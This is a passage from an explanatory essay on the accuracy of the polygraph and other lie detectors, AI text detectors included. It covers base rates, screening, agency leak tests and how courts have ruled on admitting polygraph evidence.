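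Agencies can also mistake such admissions for proof that the test is accurate. Some officials of the US Department of Energy thought their programme highly accurate because all 85 employees whose tests indicated deception had eventually admitted a minor security infraction. But people told the National Research Council committee many times that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one. To find out whether the polygraph had picked out the right people, the department would have had to put some of those who passed through the same interrogation and count their admissions too.

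The psychologist Aldert Vrij, who debates Grubin in the podcast, complains that practitioners quote the figures for specific-incident tests when selling much vaguer tests. He admires the concealed information test, has doubts about the comparison question test, and thinks least of the routine polygraph testing of sex offenders on probation, which Grubin helped to introduce in Britain. Grubin defends this routine testing because it brings out information. In his study, probation areas that used the polygraph saw about five times as many new and relevant disclosures as areas that did not. Vrij agrees that disclosures increase, but says whichever interview comes last will produce new ones and the tests have had no effect on reoffending. Even if the disclosures are as valuable as Grubin says, they do not show how often the polygraph is right about offenders who disclose nothing.

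### Two later reviews

Researchers still disagree about whether the evidence for the polygraph has improved since the committee's report. In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the fifteen years of research that followed the report. They concluded that the quality of the research had changed little, that the test's error rate was still unknown and that the committee's conclusions still stood. They also said that defenders of the polygraph had misrepresented the report as support for their claims of 90 percent accuracy.

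Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, were much more favourable. They pooled 138 sets of results, 59 of them too recent for the committee to have seen. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the truth and the examiner's verdict, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. An inconclusive verdict lowers the correlation, but by less than a mistake does. The pooled correlation was 0.69, which they convert to an accuracy index of about 0.91.

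They call their estimate conservative because they included studies that earlier reviewers had rejected as weak. That would follow if weak studies tended to understate the polygraph's accuracy, but a study can also be weak because its methods overstate it, as the methods of the Department of Defense studies did.

The main disagreement is over whether results from laboratory volunteers apply to frightened suspects. Honts and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 when volunteers had no incentive to pass, 0.65 when they could earn something, and 0.76 when the test had real consequences. They conclude that the polygraph works much the same way in both settings, and that laboratory studies, if anything, understate its accuracy.

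This reading is reasonable, but nearly all the results with real consequences came from field studies, and almost all of those used confessions to decide who was guilty. The higher correlation could therefore come from the stakes or from the confessions. In the laboratory experiments, which did not rely on confessions, the difference between some incentive and none was not statistically significant.

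Honts and colleagues concede that the similarity of the field studies' methods is a weakness, but they point to two field studies that established guilt differently, by testing people in pairs. These had correlations of 0.72 and 0.80, compared with an average of 0.71 for all the field studies. This is the best evidence in their paper that confessions do not explain the result, but it comes from only two studies, and critics also dispute the paired method. One of the three researchers, Handler, works for Converus, a company that sells lie detection tests.

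The dispute over the polygraph's accuracy matters a great deal to a detective with three suspects, but much less to an agency that screens its staff. Honts and colleagues left broad pre-employment screening out of their analysis, so their results don't directly support it. And if lying on the relevant questions is rare enough, most people who fail will be truthful, whichever side is right.

### How likely a person who fails is to be lying

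Suppose an agency tests N people, and a share b of them, the base rate, are lying. The test flags a share s of the liars (its sensitivity) and a share f of the truthful people (its false positive rate). There are N × b liars, so it flags s × N × b of them. There are N × (1 − b) truthful people, so it flags f × N × (1 − b) of those. The positive predictive value is the number of liars flagged divided by everybody flagged, and N cancels out:

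positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The National Research Council committee considered a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold at which it catches half of the liars. Such a test also flags about 12 percent of truthful people. If half of the people tested are lying, someone who fails has an 81 percent chance of being a liar. If one in 1,000 is lying, that chance is 0.4 percent.

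Odds make the reason easier to see. Failing this test multiplies the odds of guilt by s divided by f, which is a little over four. Prior odds of one to one become about four to one, while prior odds of one to 999 become about four to 999. The test result is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the agency needed far more evidence in the second.

This is why, within the ranges the committee considered, the base rate affects the result more than the test's accuracy or threshold does. The committee estimated that there are about 1,000 times as many false alarms for each guilty person caught when one in 1,000 of those tested is guilty as when half are.

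The base rate also affects how informative a pass is. Honts and colleagues calculated this for a typical group of studies, assuming that 66 percent of those tested were guilty, which is about the conviction rate among people charged in American state courts. Failing the test raises the probability of guilt from 66 to 90 percent. Passing raises the probability of innocence from 34 to 81 percent, so at that base rate a prosecutor learns more from a pass than from a fail.

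### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The committee considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it expected the polygraph to achieve in practice. The table compares using the test at two thresholds with passing everybody without a test.

| | Threshold that catches most spies | Threshold that flags few loyal employees | No test, everybody passes |
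|---|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Loyal employees flagged | 1,598 | 39 | 0 |
| Share of those flagged who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% | nobody flagged |
| Share of all employees classified correctly | 84.0% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

With the first threshold, 1,606 people fail, and the agency has to find eight spies among 1,598 innocent people. With the second, it has only 41 people to investigate, but eight spies pass. A seller could truthfully advertise the test at the second threshold as more than 99.5 percent accurate, but passing everybody would be 99.9 percent accurate and would catch no spies.

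The more favourable figures from Honts and colleagues do not change the result much. Their pooled sensitivity was 88 percent and their false positive rate about 16 percent, though they warn that these averages combine studies with different thresholds. At these rates, testing the same 10,000 employees would catch about nine spies and flag nearly 1,570 loyal employees.

The formula also shows how accurate a test must be for half of the people it flags to be spies. If it catches 80 percent of spies, it can flag no more than about one loyal employee in 1,250. The committee's hypothetical test flags one loyal employee in six.

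The true number of spies is unknown, but the committee thought it very low. In 2003 it knew of one major spy caught in the FBI, among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history. Lesser offences are more common, so the base rate would be much higher if the agency wanted to find everyone who had ever mentioned classified information to a spouse. A failed test would then be more likely to be correct, but the offence would be much less serious.

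The committee advised agencies not to rely on the polygraph for screening. It allowed that they might use a failed test as a reason to investigate further, but not as grounds for dismissal. Doctors often use imperfect tests this way because they can follow a doubtful scan with a more accurate test, such as a biopsy. No such follow-up test exists for the polygraph.

Several agencies, including the Department of Energy, seemed to have chosen something like the second threshold, since few of their employees failed. The committee thought this might still deter some people from spying. But it warned that officials who trust the test may relax other precautions, even though nearly every spy would pass at this threshold.

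### Thresholds in practice

In practice, examiners apply different thresholds, although the table uses a single one set by the agency. In a 1981 study, six experienced interpreters read the polygraph charts of 30 people tested after a mock crime and rated on an eight-point scale how sure they were that each was guilty. With the cutoff at the same point on the scale, the most cautious interpreter would have failed 27 percent of the innocent people and the least cautious 76 percent.

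An examiner's suspicions can also strengthen a person's reactions, and some examiners told the committee that they could influence reactions deliberately. An examiner who deliberately strengthens the reactions of someone they suspect has in effect lowered the threshold for that person, although the official scoring rule has not changed.

Reported accuracy also depends on how an agency treats inconclusive results. An examiner who calls every difficult chart inconclusive and leaves those charts out of the count can report very high accuracy. In nine sets of results from the Department of Defense's polygraph institute, the share of inconclusive tests ranged from none to half.

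The FBI has done the opposite, according to Honts and colleagues. They cite an FBI polygraph instructor who testified in a 2016 criminal case that the bureau cares greatly about missing guilty people and very little about failing innocent ones, and that it treats an inconclusive result as a sign of deception. Honts calculated from government data that 83 percent of innocent people who take the test under this policy will face an interrogation. He defends the comparison question test, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate. He worries that some of those innocent people will make false confessions.

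A sensible threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common the target condition is. The committee recommended a lenient threshold where guilt is rare, since nearly all the mistakes will then be false alarms, and a strict one where guilt is common, so a threshold chosen for suspects will be wrong for job applicants. A threshold may also stop working when the material changes, as happened when researchers set one for a language-model lie detector on ordinary text and then used it on models trained to lie.

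### Software that detects AI-written text

The same arithmetic applies to a university that wants to catch students who submit essays written by a chatbot. Suppose it runs 2,000 essays through software that flags 90 percent of those written by AI and 1 percent of those students wrote themselves.

| | 10% of essays are AI-written | 1% of essays are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
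| Students' own essays flagged | 18 of 1,800 | 19.8 of 1,980, on average |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 48% |

The university cannot tell from the software's error rates which column applies to it. It would need to know how many of its students use chatbots to write their essays, which is part of what it bought the software to find out.

A teacher can raise the base rate by checking only the essays that already look suspicious. If half of those are AI-written, 99 percent of the flags will be right. This works only if the suspicion comes from something the software does not measure, such as references to books that do not exist. If the teacher suspects an essay because its prose is bland and predictable, and the software flags it for the same reason, the flag adds little evidence.

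Even with a low false positive rate, the risk of a false flag also adds up over a degree. If each essay has a 1 percent chance of a false flag, a student who writes 40 essays without any help has a 33 percent chance of at least one. That assumes the software's mistakes fall on students at random. If it tends to misjudge a certain style of writing, most students will never be flagged and a few will face repeated accusations.

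In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of them as AI-written, but they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common words. A false positive rate measured on native speakers would therefore have been far too low for the exam candidates.

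Detectors also differ greatly. In January 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released one that flagged 26 percent of AI-written texts and 9 percent of human-written ones in the company's own tests. At those rates, if 10 percent of essays were AI-written, only about one in four flagged essays would have been AI-written. OpenAI withdrew the detector within six months because of its low accuracy.

More recent commercial products can be much better. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts whose origin they knew. The best, Pangram, made almost no mistakes of either kind, even on very short passages and on AI text that other software had reworded to disguise it. They suggest that a school should first decide what false positive rate it can accept and then choose a detector that stays below it. Only Pangram could keep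 its false positive rate below 0.5 percent without missing much more AI text.

At a false positive rate of 0.5 percent and a sensitivity of 90 percent, about 65 percent of flags would be right even if only 1 percent of essays were AI-written. That is an improvement, but not enough to justify punishing a student on a flag alone. A university would also have to check that these rates hold for its own students, including those writing in a second language, and for the chatbots they use now. Regulators have found that sellers' own figures are a poor substitute for such checks.

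### The iBorderCtrl lie detector

iBorderCtrl, the European Union's trial of lie detection at borders, had weaker evidence behind it. The European Commission gave the project a €4.5 million grant. Travellers were to answer questions on camera before their journey, and software would score their faces for deception to help border guards decide whom to question further. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) examined the developers' published tests.

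The developers had filmed 32 people playing truthful or deceptive travellers. Some of the deceptive ones had a false identity and packed a suitcase with soap powder that stood for drugs. Each person answered 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?" A neural network learned to tell true answers from false ones using 38 features, nearly all of them signs such as blinking, reddening and head movements.

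The developers tested the network on new people by training it nine times, each time leaving out one truthful and one deceptive person and then scoring those two. On average, it was right about 74 percent of the time for deceptive people and 76 percent for truthful ones. But it was right only 10 percent of the time for one deceptive person and 100 percent for five others. With only 18 people and such uneven results, the averages are weak evidence of how well the system would judge the next traveller.

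The developers also reported results of about 95 percent, but in those tests the network had already seen other footage of the same people in training. The difference of some 20 points suggests that it had partly learned how these particular people looked when they played their parts. The 86,586 training examples were short video segments of the same few people.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik then supposed that the averages were right and that 5 percent of travellers lie. Out of 1,000 travellers, the system would flag about 37 of the 50 liars and 232 truthful people, so fewer than one flag in seven would be right. If one traveller in 1,000 lied, about one flag in 330 would be right. About one traveller in four would have to lie for a flag to be as likely right as wrong. A border guard who only asks flagged travellers a few more questions might tolerate the false flags, but the system would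 also fail to flag about a quarter of the liars.

The border pilots used volunteers. Testing volunteers with nothing to hide can show how often a system flags honest people, but not how often it catches liars. In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept answered iBorderCtrl's questions honestly at the border between Serbia and Hungary, and the system marked four of her 16 answers as false. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it matches the false positive rate of about a quarter expected from the developers' laboratory figures.

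Better software might not transfer to borders either. Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Deception Detection from Videos*, tested their own system on five sets of videos, including people describing photographs, witnesses and defendants in real trials, and players in a dice game. It did better than chance, but it did worse on the games and photographs, where little was at stake, than on the trials. The facial signs associated with lying also differed between sets, and Dinges and colleagues concluded that developers need training examples from the situation where they intend to use the software. For a border agency, that means footage of real travellers whose lies somebody has independently confirmed.

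One of the five sets comes from a game on an American television show in which celebrities either describe an object truthfully or lie about it. Other researchers had reached 69 percent accuracy on it, against 55 percent for people watching the same clips. But about 65 percent of the answers are deceptive, so a program that called every answer a lie would have done nearly as well. Beating human viewers is not much of an achievement either, since people can barely detect lies from nonverbal cues, according to *Lie Detection*, a review in Current Directions in Psychological Science.

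### A trial of AI in breast cancer screening

Doctors in Sweden have tested an AI breast cancer detection system in the setting where they meant to use it. Few women who come for screening have breast cancer, so the low base rate causes the same difficulty as it does in screening for spies. Gommers and colleagues published the trial's main results in The Lancet in January 2026.

The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women who had come for routine mammograms (breast X-rays) to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's images, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other, an AI system scored each woman's images for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the highest-risk images, and one radiologist read the rest.

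The radiologists who worked with the AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent in the other group. The false positive rate was about 1.5 percent in both groups. In interim results, the reading workload fell by 44 percent with the AI. About eight women in 1,000 had cancer, so by the formula above roughly 30 percent of those called back would have it. That share is far higher than for the committee's test for spies, mainly because the false positive rate is about a tenth as high. The doctors could also use further scans and biopsies to find out which women had cancer.

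The trial also measured what the AI added to existing practice, because the comparison was with two radiologists working as usual. An agency could run a similar trial of the polygraph by deciding at random which employees take it in addition to a background check. But it would struggle to count the spies the polygraph missed. In Sweden, the researchers followed the women until the next screening and counted the cancers doctors diagnosed in the meantime. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, whereas a spy who passes a polygraph test may never be discovered.

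The results leave some doubt about how much the women benefited. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. The radiologists may also have found more slow-growing cancers that would never have done harm, which would raise the measured sensitivity but could lead to unnecessary treatment. There is much stronger evidence that the AI saves radiologists' time without causing them to miss more cancers. A hospital with different equipment or less experienced radiologists would still need to check that it gets the same results.

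## Why people trust an instrument that has not been shown to work

The Swedish trial measured what AI added to radiologists' ordinary work. The National Research Council committee found essentially no evidence of that kind for the polygraph. US agencies still use it, and they now also test staff they suspect of talking to journalists. Their officials can point to real benefits, since people do confess to examiners and some may behave better because they expect a test. But the polygraph could have both benefits even if it couldn't detect lies.

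### Usefulness without accuracy

The committee called such benefits utility and treated them separately from validity. Suppose a clerk believes the machine will expose him if he lies about a theft. He may confess before the examiner switches it on, or he may decide not to steal because he knows a test is coming. The committee thought any technique is likely to have this effect, "whether or not it is valid", if people expect it to catch liars and expect to suffer when they fail the test.

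Some examiners hold much the same view. Thomas Mauriello, a former Defense Department agent who has given about 1,200 tests, says the polygraph does not detect lies and is most effective at getting people to confess or disclose something. People have confessed to him before he attached the sensors, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025).

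The committee compared the polygraph with a "bogus pipeline", an inert machine that the person under interrogation believes to be a polygraph. It knew of no evidence that people admit more to an examiner with a real polygraph. But there was no direct research on the polygraph's utility, so the two could still differ. An agency could test this by connecting a random half of its applicants to a working machine and the other half to one that draws charts recorded from somebody else, without telling the examiners which is which. If the polygraph can detect lies, examiners with real charts should ask about the right subjects more often and obtain more admissions.

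Without such a comparison, an agency can easily credit the machine with what the interview achieved. In 2010 US Customs and Border Protection argued for testing all its job applicants. According to a Senate report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the agency said that less than 1 percent of applicants cleared by a polygraph later failed their background investigation, compared with roughly 22 percent of those who had not taken the test. An investigation cost $3,200 on average, so the polygraph seemed to save money. Congress backed the policy in the *Anti-Border Corruption Act of 2010*, which cites 129 corruption arrests among the agency's officials since 2003.

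Government auditors later examined a sample of 380 of these tests. Nearly 20 percent of the applicants had made disqualifying admissions, on matters such as drug smuggling, in the interview before the polygraph, according to an article from American Military University. These may have been mostly the people who would have failed the investigation. If so, of every 100 applicants, 22 would have failed and about 20 of those would have made such admissions in the interview, leaving two among the other 80, or 2.5 percent. The polygraph would then account only for the drop from 2.5 percent to below 1 percent. This is only a possibility, because the two sets of figures come from different years and may not count the same offences, but the agency's comparison does not rule it out.

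The agency then gave the polygraph to about 2,300 applicants who had already made such admissions, at $2,200 each, or about $5 million in all. Applicants may speak frankly in the interview only because they know the polygraph comes next, but they would be just as frank if the machine were inert and they believed it worked.

Relying on belief in the polygraph also has drawbacks. The committee warned that screening could lower morale and drive away people with rare skills. It worried most about overconfidence among security officials. Because these officials can also be tested, an agency that wants its employees to believe in the polygraph risks making the officials overconfident. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for the Soviet Union, according to Stars and Stripes (2025).

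The committee expected that evidence against a technique's validity would reduce its utility in the long run. That has not happened to the polygraph, more than twenty years after the committee published its own evidence.

### Forer's experiment and satisfied customers

Phrenologists' clients told them that the readings were right, so they did not need confessions. An experiment published in 1949 by the American psychologist Bertram Forer showed that such praise is weak evidence. He gave 39 students a personality test and a week later handed each of them a sketch supposedly based on their answers. The students rated how well the sketch described them on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was 4.26.

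Forer had given every student the same sketch, made up of 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book. One was that the student had a good deal of unused ability, and another was that he was sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. It was reasonable for the students to accept these statements, which are true of nearly everybody, but they were wrong to conclude that the test had discovered something about them. To judge the test, a student would have to know whether the sketch fitted him better than it fitted other students.

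William Cooper Nell, a client of the Fowler brothers, was in the same position. He could accept that he was high-minded and dignified, but so could most people who paid for a reading. A phrenologist also had an advantage over Forer, since he could see the client's clothes and hear him talk before describing his character. We would expect clients to be satisfied whether phrenology was true or worthless.

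A fairer test would give each client five readings, only one of them based on his own head, and ask him to pick it out. Clients would be right one time in five by guessing, and more often if the readings contained anything specific to them. A company that sells AI personality reports could run this test cheaply. Testimonials from employers who use such reports have another weakness, because employers see how their hires turned out but not how the rejected applicants would have done.

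### US government polygraph tests in 2025 and 2026

US agencies have made different choices about the polygraph. The Department of Energy began screening staff in 1999, after evidence that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department hoped to deter leaks, detect them early, issue interim clearances faster and let employees resolve doubts about themselves. In 2006, after the National Research Council's report, it stopped testing people without a specific cause. The number of employees covered fell from an earlier estimate of more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

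Intelligence agencies still require staff to take a polygraph every few years to keep their clearance. These tests already covered leaks to the press in 2015. The Federation of American Scientists' *New DNI Guidance on Polygraph Testing Against Leaks* describes instructions from that year requiring examiners to explain that unauthorised recipients of classified information include any journalist.

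In February 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ordered her department to ask about unauthorised contact with the media and nonprofit organisations in every polygraph it gave. Bloomberg Government's *Noem Directs Polygraph Use to Target Homeland Security Leaks* (2025) reports that she cited the harmful effects of leaks, which officials blamed for foiling immigration enforcement. A spokeswoman later defended the tests by saying that the department is a national security agency. The FBI gave a similar reason for testing its own staff. In the Washington Examiner's *FBI is the latest agency to deploy polygraph testing in leak investigations*, a spokesperson cites the seriousness of the leaks and the potential damage to the bureau's security protocols. These reasons explain why the agencies wanted to find leakers, but they are not evidence that a polygraph can identify them.

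Taylor, Hesson and colleagues reported for Reuters in 2025 that managers in the departments of Homeland Security, Justice and Defense had told staff to take polygraphs after unclassified information appeared in the press. Homeland Security tested at least four people who had attended one meeting, including the acting head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA put one employee on paid leave after an inconclusive result. Another Homeland Security employee resigned rather than take the test, for fear of a false accusation. Officials could mistake a resignation like that for evidence that the polygraph drives out leakers.

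The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025) describes a draft Pentagon plan for random polygraph tests among its headquarters staff of more than 5,000. A former senior defence official said "there may be some goodness" in the idea but called it a scare tactic. If the purpose is to frighten people, the test's accuracy hardly matters. Earlier that year the White House had paused the Pentagon's leak tests after an adviser to the defence secretary complained that he and his team might have to take one.

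By August 2026 investigators were giving polygraph tests again. They asked roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, the officers and civilians who support the country's top military officer, whether they had given journalists unauthorised information, including about the munitions shortage. In TheWrap's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026), a Pentagon spokesman says the department takes leaks of classified information extremely seriously, but he does not comment on the investigation.

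According to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026), several dozen people, including combatant commanders, took tests that summer, and two sources said nobody failed the questions about leaking to the media. These tests may have been fairly accurate, because a question about one news story is closer to a specific-incident test than to ordinary screening. But at the 16 percent false positive rate that Honts and colleagues found, about six of 36 innocent people should fail, and the chance that none would is about one in 500. The examiners therefore probably used a much more lenient threshold, or further questioned people who reacted strongly and then cleared them. With a lenient threshold, a leaker would probably have passed too.

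In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) draws on a 27-year career at the CIA to call polygraph tests more theatre than fact, and is wary of how certain they can seem.

### How people respond to an AI's verdict

Police, employers and schools already use AI lie detectors, according to Oravec (2024) in *From Polygraphs to Truth Machines*. Researchers have run experiments on how people respond to the verdicts, which is easier to do than with the polygraph because they can invent an AI of any accuracy.

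Von Schenk and colleagues (2024) built a real lie-detection program. They trained it on true and false statements that people wrote about their weekend plans, and it classified about 67 percent of the statements correctly. The researchers then paid other participants for correctly judging which statements were lies. One group had no help, another always saw the program's verdict, and a third could ask for it, either free or for a small fee. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the program was.

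Without the lie-detection program, people were reluctant to accuse anyone. Only a minority of those who could request its verdict did so, but they almost always followed it. They were also more willing to make an accusation when it judged a statement to be a lie than people who saw the verdict without requesting it. They may already have trusted the program more, which limits what the experiment shows about the effect of requesting a verdict. But this makes the result more relevant to real buyers, because a police force that buys a lie detector has also chosen to use one. About a third of the verdicts from a program like this one will be wrong, and if officers follow them, some people will face accusations that nobody would otherwise have made.

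*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it helps to tell people how good the AI is. Participants read five transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. They guessed who was telling the truth in each, then saw GPT-4's guesses and could switch. The researchers picked the transcripts so that GPT-4 was right about one, two or three of the five. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

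People who did not know that their AI adviser was right only 20 percent of the time did significantly worse than they had on their own. When they knew, they relied on it less and the loss disappeared. The 60 percent adviser improved people's results whether or not they knew its accuracy, while the 40 percent adviser did not help even when they knew. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the harm from poor advisers to people assuming that the AI was better than it was. Each level of accuracy was tested with a single set of five transcripts, so other transcripts might give somewhat different results.

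*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, December 2025) found people too sceptical of a lie-detecting AI rather than too trusting. In the experiment, 373 participants each judged ten short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation. Half of the accounts contained lies. With each account, participants saw the AI's verdict on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and gave their own on the same scale. The AI did not exist, and the researchers made up its verdicts so that they were right 54 percent of the time for some participants and 89 percent for others. Participants knew which accuracy rate applied to them.

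| | AI right 54% of the time | AI right 89% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI called an account a lie, average move towards "true" | 21.8 points | 17.0 points |
| When the AI called an account true, average move towards "lie" | 7.8 points | 2.7 points |
| Accuracy index of the AI alone | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy index of participants who saw its verdicts | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Participants departed more from the AI's accusations than from its other verdicts, and more still when the accusation was confident. Loconte and colleagues had expected people to follow an accurate AI more closely the more confident it was. To explain the result, they suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies and hesitate to accuse somebody falsely. Consistent with the first explanation, participants who thought they were better than the AI departed from it more.

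Some of the pattern would appear even if people ignored the AI's confidence. Someone who rated every account +10 (slightly truthful) would be 15 points from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 55 points from a confident one at −45. The researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. The fall in the accuracy index from 0.90 to 0.76 is stronger evidence, because it shows that people discarded good information. However, they had nothing to gain by being right, and their accusations harmed nobody.

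This does not contradict von Schenk's result. Everyone in the later experiment saw the AI's verdicts, so the experiment cannot show how often the same people would have accused someone without them. An AI may lead people to make more accusations than they would alone, but fewer than it recommends.

Neither result supports the common assurance that a person will check the machine. In a 2021 experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, which Loconte and colleagues summarise, a program alone was right 69 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts. Telling people how accurate the tool was protected them from a very inaccurate one in the television experiment, but did not stop them from making a very accurate one's results worse in the December study.

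The sales figures a seller may cite are weak evidence that its tool works. The television experiment suggests that people rely on an unknown AI according to what they expect of it, and advertising can raise expectations without improving accuracy. Repeat sales are better evidence when buyers soon discover a tool's mistakes, as they do with a spam filter. An agency that buys a lie detector rarely learns which of the people who passed were lying, so it can keep buying the device for years without discovering its mistakes.

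## How courts judged the polygraph

In a trial, unlike in staff screening, the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to attack a lie detector's results, and a judge first decides whether the jury may hear them. American judges have made that decision since 1922. They have nearly always kept the results out, but they have disagreed about why.

### Frye v. United States

James Alphonso Frye was accused of murdering a Washington doctor. He had confessed and then withdrawn the confession. Lepore (2015), in *On Evidence*, discovered that Frye's lawyers were students in Marston's evening course on legal psychology. Marston visited Frye in jail in June 1922, measured his blood pressure while he answered questions, and was ready to testify that Frye had told the truth.

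At the trial in July, the defence tried several ways to introduce this evidence, and the judge, Walter McCoy, refused them all. McCoy said the jury had to decide whether Frye was telling the truth on the witness stand, not whether he had told it in jail a month earlier. Judging truthfulness was "what the jury is for", he said, and he would consider the test when it was as well developed as the telephone. He admitted that he had spent less than five minutes on Marston's papers and meant to read them after his vacation. Lepore thinks he had in fact read one of the studies carefully enough to see its flaws, which were that Marston had picked the cases by hand and had no control group.

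The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder, and his lawyers appealed. Days after they filed, federal agents arrested Marston on fraud charges over a failed fabric business. The case against him never went to trial, but Lepore thinks the publicity can hardly have helped Frye.

The appeals court ruled against Frye in December 1923, in a 669-word opinion that cited no earlier case and no scientific work. The court said it was hard to define when a discovery passes from the experimental to the demonstrable stage. It held that the principle behind expert testimony must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" before a court admits the testimony. In its view, Marston's test did not yet have that standing among "physiological and psychological authorities".

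The opinion also summarised Marston's theory that fear of the examination raises blood pressure most at the start and then fades, while a lie raises it further as the questions approach the crime. If that were true, an examiner could tell a frightened innocent suspect from a liar, and telling them apart is the polygraph's main difficulty. Marston could have tested the theory, but the court asked only what other scientists thought, not whether he had tested it or how often he was wrong. Relying on scientists' opinions was reasonable because judges cannot repeat experiments, but it works only if judges ask the right scientists.

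### Who counts as the field

Polygraph examiners accept the polygraph. Ross notes that the American Polygraph Association says a properly performed test is more than 90 percent accurate. If examiners are the relevant field, the polygraph easily passes the *Frye* test. By the same reasoning, a court in 1850 could have admitted a reading of the defendant's skull, because phrenologists generally accepted phrenology.

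Academic psychologists are more doubtful, but how doubtful depends on the question. In *Lee v. Martinez*, a New Mexico Supreme Court opinion, Minzner (2004) compares four surveys of scientists. The Gallup Organization conducted the first, and Susan Amato repeated it for a master's thesis that Honts supervised. Iacono and his colleague Lykken, both critics of the polygraph, ran the third, and Honts led the fourth. All four included members of the Society for Psychophysiological Research, which studies the link between mental states and bodily reactions.

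| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1982 | 155 society members | Is the polygraph a useful tool alongside other information? | 61% |
| Amato, 1993 | 136 society members | The same | 60% |
| Iacono and Lykken, 1997 | 195 of 216 society members | Does the comparison question test rest on sound psychological principles? | 36% |
| Iacono and Lykken, 1997 | 168 of 249 fellows of the American Psychological Association | The same | 30% |
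| Honts, 2002 | 38 of 366 society members | Do published polygraph studies use generally accepted scientific methods? | 91% |
| Honts, 2002 | 55 of 205 members of the American Psychology-Law Society | The same | 96% |

These answers are compatible. A scientist can think a test useful alongside other evidence without believing the theory behind it, and can approve of a study's methods without being impressed by its results. Iacono and Lykken's survey is the strongest evidence about the theory, because nine in ten of the society's members replied to it, compared with only about one in ten for Honts's survey. More than 70 percent of both groups in Iacono and Lykken's survey thought the concealed information test had a sound basis, so they were not hostile to every kind of lie test.

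A judge who applies the *Frye* test has to choose a field and a question before counting experts' opinions. In 1923 the court chose physiologists and psychologists without giving a reason. The choice was good because they understood the science and did not earn their living from lie detection.

### Daubert, Kumho Tire and Rule 702

The US Supreme Court abandoned general acceptance as the federal test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. It held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye*, and that trial judges must satisfy themselves that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable, in the courts' sense of trustworthy. It suggested several things to consider:

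- whether anybody can test the theory or technique, and whether anybody has;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate, and whether there are standards for carrying it out;
- whether the relevant scientific community widely accepts it.

In federal courts, general acceptance became one consideration among several. State courts do not have to follow the federal rules, and Lepore reported in 2015 that fifteen states and the District of Columbia still used *Frye*.

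In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony. The expert was an engineer who said he could tell, mainly by looking at and feeling a burst tyre, that a defect had caused the accident. The Federal Judicial Center's *Supreme Court's Trilogy on Admissibility of Expert Testimony* quotes legal scholars who expected the decision to matter as much as *Daubert*. The justices also said that general acceptance within a discipline does not show that testimony is reliable if the discipline itself is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example.

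After *Daubert*, most federal appeals courts let trial judges decide case by case whether to admit polygraph evidence, and they kept excluding it. In a rare exception in 1995, a federal judge in New Mexico agreed to admit a test that a man accused of tax evasion had passed, but the government dropped the charges before a jury could hear about it.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the requirements for expert testimony, and rule-makers tightened it on 1 December 2023. According to *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, published by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the party offering an expert must show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets four conditions. The testimony must help the judge or jury deciding the facts, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application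 of them to the case.

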